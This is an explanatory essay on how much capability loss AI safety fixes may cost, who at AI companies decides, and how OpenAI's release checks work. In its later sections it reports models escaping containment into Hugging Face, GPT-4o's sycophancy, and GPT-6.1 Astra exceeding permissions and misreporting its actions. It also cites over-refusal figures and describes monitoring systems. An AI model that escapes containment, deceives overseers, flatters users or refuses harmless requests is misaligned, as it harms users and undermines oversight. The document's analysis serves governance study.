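# How much lost performance is acceptable in a safety fix, and who decides

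## What a safety fix can cost, and what has to be decided

A safety fix is a change to an existing product meant to reduce the harm it can do. Carmakers recall cars, chip companies patch processors, and AI companies retrain their models or put filters in front of them. Some of these changes also make the product perform worse in ordinary use, so somebody has to decide how much lost performance is acceptable.

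In *SAVeR²*, for example, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained a small reasoning model (a language model that writes out its working before it answers) to stop going along with harmful requests. The model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its share of safe responses on two collections of harmful prompts rose from 52% to 99%. Its average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.50 to 64.82, but its score on one of the coding tests, LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The retrained model also refused 47.67% of the harmless requests in three test sets of requests written to look suspicious, compared with 4.67% for the original. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced those refusals to 22.33% but also lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts by about three points.

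The fix barely lowers the model's average score, but it makes the model noticeably worse at programming and causes it to refuse some harmless questions.

A capability regression is a loss of useful performance compared with a stated baseline, which here is the original model. When the regression comes from making an AI model safer, researchers call it the safety tax, or alignment tax. A regression threshold is the largest capability regression that the people responsible will accept in exchange for a safety fix.

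### Where the loss comes from

Retraining lowers performance because the same parameters serve many purposes. Each training step adjusts them to improve the model's refusals, which can disturb what they contribute to arithmetic or coding. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this interference as one important cause among several, alongside the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals, training settings and the sensitivity of the tests. Developers can train under a constraint meant to protect chosen skills, but when Sun, Liu and colleagues did this, the coding score still fell.

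A filter reduces performance without changing the model itself. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a request that sets off a classifier goes to Opus 5, a capable model that is weaker at biology. Sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback.

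Some false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, are deliberate. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and users find ways to trick them, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this the safety margin. According to Anthropic's help pages, most requests blocked on the current version, Fable 5.2, may still get an answer from a weaker model, but some, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get none. The fallback reduces the loss but also makes it easier to overlook, because a tester who counts only refusals will miss the requests that a weaker model answered.

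Safeguards also take money and time to run. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a set of learned rules for a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. The rules raised the mean cost of a run from 15.8 to 16.2 cents and the number of tool calls by 4.1%. Across 300 runs, reviewers counted 129 cases in which the rules prevented an abnormal action, and in 29 of those, some harmless work was also left undone. That unfinished work probably matters more than the extra half cent. For a robot, delay can be the larger worry. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures delay as a latency ratio, the mean time per episode with the safeguard divided by the mean time without it. A safeguard that checks every action may also lower the rate at which the robot can issue commands.

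Finally, a maker can remove abilities. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent do only what a list of permissions allows. Success on harmless tasks fell by 6.5%. Codex did worse with the system, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI did as well as before. Users may not know a limit exists. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic backed away from hidden limits after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

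### The safety tax as a number

Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the safety tax as a subtraction. In simpler symbols than theirs, it reads:

$$T = S_D(M_{\text{before}}) - S_D(M_{\text{after}})$$

T is the tax, M_before is the model before safety training, and M_after is the same model afterwards. D is the set of tests, which must be the same both times, and S_D is a model's score on them. A positive T is a loss in performance, and a negative T is an improvement. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the tax is 65.50 − 64.82 = 0.68 points on the average score and 6.03 points on LiveCodeBench alone.

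Sun, Liu and colleagues use a version that counts any improvement as zero, which matters when there are several tests. Applying their rule to each of the five tests separately and then averaging the results gives the same model a tax of 1.21 points, because gains in general knowledge and mathematics no longer offset the loss in coding.

### How large the losses are

Researchers have studied the alignment tax since at least 2021. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the name "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples. Training on the DirectRefusal data set, which pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a flat refusal, cut the share of harmful test questions the model answered from 60.4% to 0.8%. It also cut the model's average score on three mathematics and science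 tests by about half, from 63.40 to 32.49. Training on another data set, SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning before the refusal, left the average at 56.31, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions.

How bad a score of 56.31 looks depends on the baseline. It is 7 points below the reasoning model and more than 15 points above the ordinary chat model that the reasoning model was built on, which scored 40.76. The lost performance also did not always come with better safety. SafeChain training lowered the score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, by 8 points on the science test GPQA, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

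Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but there was a hint in their own data that it might not be. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point, and the SafeChain examples came from a DeepSeek-R1 model too. Perhaps the damage came from training a model to imitate text unlike its own.

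Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that guess on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. DirectRefusal cut the model's average reasoning score by about 39 points, from 57.8 to 18.5. When the model first rephrased the same examples in its own words, the score fell by about nine points, to 48.7, which is still a large loss. The safety score was 96.3% with the rephrased examples and 99.5% with the originals.

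In late 2026, Yu, Huang and colleagues reported still smaller losses in *SafeEvo*. They searched for a group of neurons, under 1% of the model, that can produce refusals by itself, and let safety training change only those neurons. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two training methods and three standard tests, 10 of the 18 scores rose, none by more than half a point, and the largest drop was 1.44 points. Ordinary retraining of the same models lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by up to 4.55 points.

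The smaller performance loss seems to come partly from changing less of the model. On Llama-3-8B, training an equally small random set of neurons lowered the GSM8K score by 1.29 points, against 1.44 for the chosen set. Choosing the right neurons did improve safety on the HarmBench collection, where harmful prompts succeeded 5.66% of the time, against 18.87% with the random set. But the small performance loss is less impressive given the results on another collection, XSTest, where the fix hardly improved safety. The model complied with 64.5% of the harmful prompts before the fix and 62.0% after, compared with 50.5% after ordinary retraining.

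Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, took the opposite approach and spread refusal more widely through the model. During training they gradually switched off the neurons that refusals depended on, so that other neurons had to take over, and afterwards they switched the original ones back on. They ran five tests on four small models, and ten of the 20 scores fell. Eight of those losses were below 2.3 points, and the largest was 3.67, on the science test ARC-Challenge. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points on every model. Gains that large can hide losses on other tests when the scores are averaged. On Llama-3.2-3B, the five-test average rose by two points, but without TruthfulQA it fell by almost one.

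There is less evidence from larger models. When Sun, Liu and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.63 to 85.29. Safety work can also start before a model is finished. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that included invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The model's rate of misaligned choices in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%, and its average score on seven tests fell by at most 4 points.

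### What these scores leave out

Users may notice a larger change than a loss of a point or two on such tests suggests, most clearly in refusals. When Yu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, its mathematics score rose by 3.72 points, but its refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 5.2% to 34.8%. Evidence on refusals can also come from small samples. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 100 harmless prompts, so one extra refusal moves the result by a point.

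The tests also have limits. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish them well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A one-point loss or gain may therefore be noise. Averages can also hide larger losses in some languages, and they leave out delay, running costs and missing features.

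### Two kinds of threshold

AI companies also use the word "threshold" in a sense that doesn't concern lost performance. A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of hazardous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one for AI that speeds up AI development. A company crosses it when its models improve at least five times as fast as a reference rate, measured over at least three months.

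A regression threshold limits how much a safety fix may reduce performance. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), researchers retrained a safety classifier after the mix of requests had changed, and accepted the new version only if it stayed within five percentage points of the measurements from the start of deployment. The classifier had wrongly blocked 1.92% of harmless items, so that figure could rise to 6.92%, or 3.6 times the original rate. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, could fall from 81.05% to 76.05%. The recall limit works as a safety floor, the minimum safety result that a release must reach, however much performance is lost in reaching it.

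The two kinds of threshold are easiest to confuse when a fix targets an ability directly. When Fable 5 passes a biology question to Opus 5, the user gets a weaker answer. That is the purpose of the fix if the user is an attacker, but it is a capability regression for a biologist with an ordinary question. A dangerous-capability threshold may be the reason the safeguard exists, but someone still has to decide how many ordinary biologists it may hinder.

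### Three choices

Every decision about a safety fix involves choosing how to measure the loss, how much loss to allow, and who decides. Measuring the loss requires a baseline and a set of tests, and the *SAVeR²* model shows how much the decision can depend on them. The fix would have passed if the limit had been a one-point loss in the model's average score. It would have failed a five-point limit on any single test because of the coding result, and it would also have failed almost any limit on refusals of harmless requests.

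Setting a limit on the performance lost to a safety fix means judging how much the added safety is worth. Clinical trials have a formal version of this limit, called the non-inferiority margin, which is how much less effective a new treatment can be than the old one without counting as unacceptably worse.

People have to set the limit, even when software applies it. A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it reaches users. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for a marketing assistant built on a language model. The gate measures, among other things, how well the answers cite evidence, and the target is 80%. A version that narrowly misses the target is held until a person reviews it. If the score is below 56%, the gate calls for a rollback, which means restoring the earlier version. The developers chose the 80% target after trial runs in which the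 assistant scored between 88% and 95%.

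## Who decides at an AI company, and how the release check runs

At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether a new model is safe enough to release, the executives decide, and a board committee can overrule them. Anthropic gives the decision to two named executives. Google DeepMind has published much less about who decides.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the job of the company's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The framework covers only harm that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. When a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards they plan to use, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for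 more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

So the group has no veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes two further provisions, which say that OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group taking part and that the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board does this through its Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, credits the committee with the final say on new models. OpenAI's own wording, that the committee "provides oversight", is weaker. The difference matters most when nobody objects, because a release that doesn't need the committee's approval can then go ahead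 without the committee reviewing it.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, made these decisions. According to Stelling and colleagues, the two received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then passed their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The Trust received the decision and the supporting report before the release, so it could object, but it had no right to refuse. Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026, so these roles may have changed.

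Google DeepMind's framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those bodies advise the decision-makers or oversee them.

### What the frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Each criterion got a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and the criteria fell into four areas that counted equally towards the total. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent between companies.

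The scores were low. The table lists them for the three companies discussed here, with the median of all twelve. The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere on each criterion.

| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
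| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 51% | 28% | 75% |

Companies were weakest at risk analysis, which includes defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest on defining one, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16%. OpenAI says how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not how probable that harm must be for the company to refuse to release a model. Many of the other definitions rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

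The companies are just as vague about how well their safeguards must work. None scored above 10% on setting a measurable target, such as a rule that attackers must get past the safeguards less than 1% of the time. This also makes it harder to set a regression threshold, because if a company hasn't said how much risk a fix must remove, nobody can tell whether a fix with a smaller capability regression would have been enough.

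Nine of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 75%. Yet Stelling and colleagues concluded that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Both findings can be true because a company can describe the steps of a decision without giving anyone the right to stop it. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having somebody whose job is to challenge management. OpenAI scored 50% there for its Safety Advisory Group, and lost marks because the leadership can decide without it. Nine companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got the only high score, 75%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

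Loose wording adds to the problem. Companies often write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let themselves relax safeguards if a competitor goes without them.

These scores measure documents, so a company that manages risk well but publishes little would score badly, while one with detailed promises could score well even if it breaks them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third of the twelve companies. I would put little weight on a gap of a few points between two companies, but these problems can't easily account for a median of 18%.

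### No published limit on lost performance

Neither of OpenAI's two safety frameworks sets a numerical limit on how much a safety fix may reduce performance. The closest thing to a limit is a statement in the 2025 framework that the Safety Advisory Group will try to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

Under that sentence, safeguards must first meet the safety floor, and the group should then prefer the least disruptive of those that do. Taken literally, a safeguard could reduce performance by any amount if no less disruptive one would meet the floor. In practice, the leadership sets the limit, because it can reject a recommendation that it thinks would reduce performance too much. OpenAI sets a threshold for each safeguard's effectiveness, but the framework gives the leadership no figure for acceptable performance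 loss.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer one has risk tiers, safety margins and a rule that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It sets no limit on capability regressions.

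The evidence for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is indirect. Stelling and colleagues report no such limit at either company, but their criteria are about risk, and they had no particular reason to look for one. A general figure would also be hard to write because it would depend so much on the choice of tests. Companies may well use internal limits for particular tests without publishing them.

### OpenAI's release check, step by step

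Most changes to a chatbot are routine updates that create no new danger on the scale of a biological weapon. These normally fall outside the Preparedness Framework but still go through a check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how that check worked in spring 2025, because an update had just gone wrong.

An update starts with further training of an existing model. Developers show the model good example answers and then let it write its own, which they score with several reward signals. A reward signal is a rating of some quality, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. Teams often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. OpenAI put that combined model through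 these steps:

| Step | What OpenAI looked at | What a bad result could do |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Count against the launch, with no stated pass mark |
| Expert spot checks | How the model behaved when experienced staff spent time using it | Count against the launch, as a matter of judgement |
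| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Block the launch |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading behaviour | Mostly help to track progress over time |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Count against the launch |

In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the results. For the most advanced models, the safety stage also included red teaming, in which people try to make the model do harm, and tests for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks.

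Only the safety evaluations could block a launch outright. If a safety fix had made the model worse at mathematics, the loss would have shown up in the offline evaluations, and someone would have had to weigh it against everything else. OpenAI described a "safety bar" that a model had to meet but no equivalent for usefulness. The safety bar mostly measured what a malicious user could do with the model, so it was much less suited to catching a model that was bad for a user who meant no harm.

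### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT. The update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information. It was designed as an ordinary product update rather than a safety fix, and it had a safety fault.

One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later concluded that the changes, though each had looked useful separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could be dangerous for people who relied on the model emotionally or were in poor mental health.

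The offline evaluations looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to weigh the good test results against the testers' vague concerns, and it decided to release the update. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the people who made that decision.

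The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In the longer account, published on May 2, it called the launch "the wrong call".

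In this case, user ratings helped train the model to be agreeable and then helped decide whether the agreeable model was good enough. The A/B test could hardly work as an independent check, since it rewarded the same fault that the training had produced. It was also too short and measured the wrong thing. A thumbs-up records only that a person enjoyed an answer today, and a flattering answer can still leave them worse off in a month.

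User ratings would also count against a real safety fix, because a model that refuses more often, or tells users they are wrong, will probably get worse ratings even when the change benefits them. A company that decides by user approval will therefore reject some fixes it should keep. Ratings are still useful evidence of a capability regression, since they can reveal needless refusals that fixed tests miss, but the company has to find out why ratings dropped before it counts the drop as lost performance.

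The rollback was the kind of trade a regression threshold is meant for, because it removed the sycophancy and presumably also the improvements that had come with it. OpenAI accepted that loss within three days of finishing the rollout, and nothing in its account suggests that it used a numerical limit to decide.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the May 2025 account, OpenAI committed itself to these changes:

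- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block one.
- It would block a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or human judgement, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release check, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more closely whether models follow its published principles of behaviour.
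- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The second rule is the most important because it reverses the choice OpenAI made in April. It also depends heavily on the people applying it, since it sets no threshold for how many testers must object or how strongly. An executive under pressure to launch could still decide that a tester's feeling isn't enough reason to delay.

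OpenAI made more changes in 2026, after a much more serious failure. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the models the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

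That 20% is one of the few figures available for how much OpenAI has agreed to give up for safety. It refers to computing power rather than answer quality, so it is weak evidence of how much worse a model OpenAI would be willing to sell. It does suggest that after a serious incident a company will accept a sacrifice it might have refused the month before.

The clearest veto rights at OpenAI now concern training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model using reward signals, before they continue it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, described the review process. One staff member who did not write the safety argument looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", to which the training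 team must reply. The head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm.

This arrangement is stronger than the one for releases, where the advisory group can only recommend. Here the safety chief can say no without persuading the rest of the leadership. But all three reviewers are still senior employees of the company, and OpenAI described the guidelines as an early version that it was still putting into practice.

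In November 2026, OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they would work inside the company and independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a sequence of protections that starts well before release, with sandboxes during research and alignment tests around internal use. Problems found at those stages are easier to fix because no customer depends on the model yet.

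It is harder to know how many people do this work inside the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The dispute matters for every decision described above because an advisory group can only be as good as the evidence it receives.

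### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI faced a similar choice seventeen months after the GPT-4o update and made the opposite decision. On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

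The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two of them. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's verdict that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

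In spring 2025, tests for deception were mostly used to track progress. By September 2026, poor results on a closely related test helped to stop the launch of a major product. That fits the rule OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o, although one case can't show that the rule was the reason. News of the Hugging Face break-in was only weeks old, so it would have been an especially bad time to release a model that exceeded its permissions.

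The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual event for developers, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. OpenAI planned to keep working with the same underlying model and use it in later versions.

Still, the case is weaker evidence about regression thresholds than it seems. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so they lost nothing they already had. OpenAI gave up an improvement, at least for a while, which is easier than taking away an ability people use every day. A harder test would be whether the company would make GPT-6 Astra itself noticeably worse to make it safer.

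On the day of the Journal's report, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to software projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Requiring a new model to be no worse than its predecessor is reasonable only if the predecessor was safe enough. If OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra mainly by that comparison, its baseline had serious faults.

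### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision but should never have been the one to make it. One reason is specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to keep its models contained and seemingly took weeks to tell officials after its agents got into Australian government medical data. The other reason would apply to any developer. The best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, so a company that holds back loses money, and its rivals can take advantage of the delay. Even if OpenAI keeps deciding well, Google, Meta or another competitor may not. Jackson wants a system in which governments can assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

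I think the best argument for letting the company decide is that its staff have the model, the full test results and the experience to interpret them, and they can stop a launch in an afternoon. A regulator would take longer and would depend on the company for much of its information. The staff are also the people most likely to spot a problem early, so it would be a mistake to take away their power to withhold a model.

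This is a good argument for letting companies withhold a model, but a much weaker one for letting them release a model without anyone else's agreement, which is what Jackson mainly objects to. A company could remain free to withhold any model and still need outside approval to release one. OpenAI moved part of the way toward this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. However, the power to evaluate a model falls short of the power to decide on it, and the same issue arises with the embedded assessors. Governments have occasionally gone further, as the United States did with its order against Claude Fable 5.

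The company has a better claim to decide how much performance to give up. An official can judge how much danger the public should have to bear, but the developer knows far more about how many refused requests a programmer or a biologist will tolerate. It might therefore be sensible for a public body to set the safety floor and for the company to find the way to reach it that loses the least performance. The GPT-4o case shows that a company can still get its part wrong, because OpenAI had ample usage data and misread it. And since a capability regression loses the company sales, while other people suffer much of the harm from an unsafe model, the company will tend to accept too small a regression if it also sets the floor.

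### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of rules already apply to these decisions, and both mainly require companies to write down what they do. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and a framework with vague wording such as "may consider" is hard to violate because it commits the company to little.

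The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society. Providers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must be able to explain why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes important changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks, but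 staff still assess them and the company decides whether to release the model.

Neither set of rules appears to limit capability loss. Stelling and colleagues mention no such limit in their summary of the two, and OpenAI's framework, written to comply with both, contains none. The rules are about danger, and a safety fix that makes a model much less useful doesn't make it more dangerous. Under its EU procedure, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and it treats an update as unnecessary if the model is "similarly safe or safer". A fix could therefore make a model refuse half of all harmless chemistry questions without requiring an updated report.

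SB 53 might still give a regression threshold some legal force. Companies can be fined for violating their own published frameworks, so a developer that included a limit on lost performance might have to keep to it. This gives a careful company a reason to publish a limit, but may also be one reason companies haven't.

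## Choosing the threshold

A company that wants to publish a limit on lost performance first needs a rule for choosing that limit. At least five such rules exist, and a fix that is acceptable under one can be unacceptable under another.

Suppose testers attack a model by trying to get dangerous help from it, and 4% of the attacks succeed. A safety fix cuts that to 1% but also lowers the model's score on a set of ordinary tasks from 80.0% to 79.2%. The company's regression threshold is one point. If the company treats that threshold as a simple cap, the fix passes, because the drop is 0.8 points.

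### A cap on each measure

Under the simplest rule, the company sets a maximum loss for every measure it cares about and accepts a fix only if it stays within all of them:

$$L_i \le c_i \quad \text{for every measure } i$$

L_i is the loss on measure i compared with the baseline, and c_i is the cap on that loss. The cap's units affect how strict it is. A drop from 80.0% to 79.2% is 0.8 percentage points, or exactly 1% of the original score, so it is 0.2 points below a one-point cap but reaches the limit of a 1% cap.

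Anyone can check a rule like this, and the company can write it down before it sees any results. Nobody has to estimate how bad an attack would be. Separate caps also stop a gain on one test from hiding a loss on another. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's averages, large gains on TruthfulQA hid losses on other tests.

The rule doesn't account for how much safety the fix adds. A fix that reduced successful attacks from 4% to 3.9% and lowered performance by 0.8 points would pass, while one that almost eliminated them but lowered performance by 1.1 points would fail. If the company uses a short list of measures, it misses losses it didn't think to look for, but a longer list makes it more likely to reject a good fix by accident. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fix that does no damage will fail at least one 64% of the time.

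### A fixed false-positive rate

A classifier gives each request a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which it blocks. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The company can therefore decide what share of harmless requests it is willing to block, and then choose the cut-off that catches the most dangerous ones:

$$\max_t \ \mathrm{TPR}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FPR}(t) \le \alpha$$

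Here t is the cut-off, TPR is the share of dangerous requests the classifier blocks, FPR is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and α is the limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after the two statisticians who used the same idea to design hypothesis tests.

The limit is set in terms that users notice, and the company can still improve safety without changing it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), researchers adjusted two cut-offs together, one for filtering requests and one for deciding which answers to review. The system still refused 10 of 250 harmless prompts, but the number of harmful prompts it answered fell from 40 to 27 out of 720. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same prompts they used for scoring, so the gain on new prompts would probably be smaller.

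A company that adjusts its cut-off until it blocks exactly 0.5% of a sample of harmless requests has met a 0.5% limit only for that sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that the true error rate is likely to be much larger than the limit, and offers a method for choosing a cut-off that blocks fewer harmless requests, to allow for sampling error. This takes a lot of data when the limit is low. To be 95% sure that the true rate is under 0.1%, a company needs a sample of about 3,000 harmless requests, even if the classifier blocks none of them.

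A more basic objection is that the rule sets no minimum for safety. If the classifier is poor, the best cut-off within the limit may still let half the attacks through. The rule also makes the company use the whole allowance, however little safety that adds. If lost task score is treated like blocked requests, the fix in the worked example uses 0.8 points of the one point allowed. If a stricter setting used the full point and cut successful attacks from 1% to 0.99%, the company would have to choose it.

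### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case of this rule. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow and block.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a prototype that they had tuned mainly to resist attack. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which they called impractically high. For an improved version, aimed at questions about chemical weapons, they set limits on false positives. They tried many combinations of cut-offs and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within all of these:

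- at most 0.5 points of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 points of extra false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious

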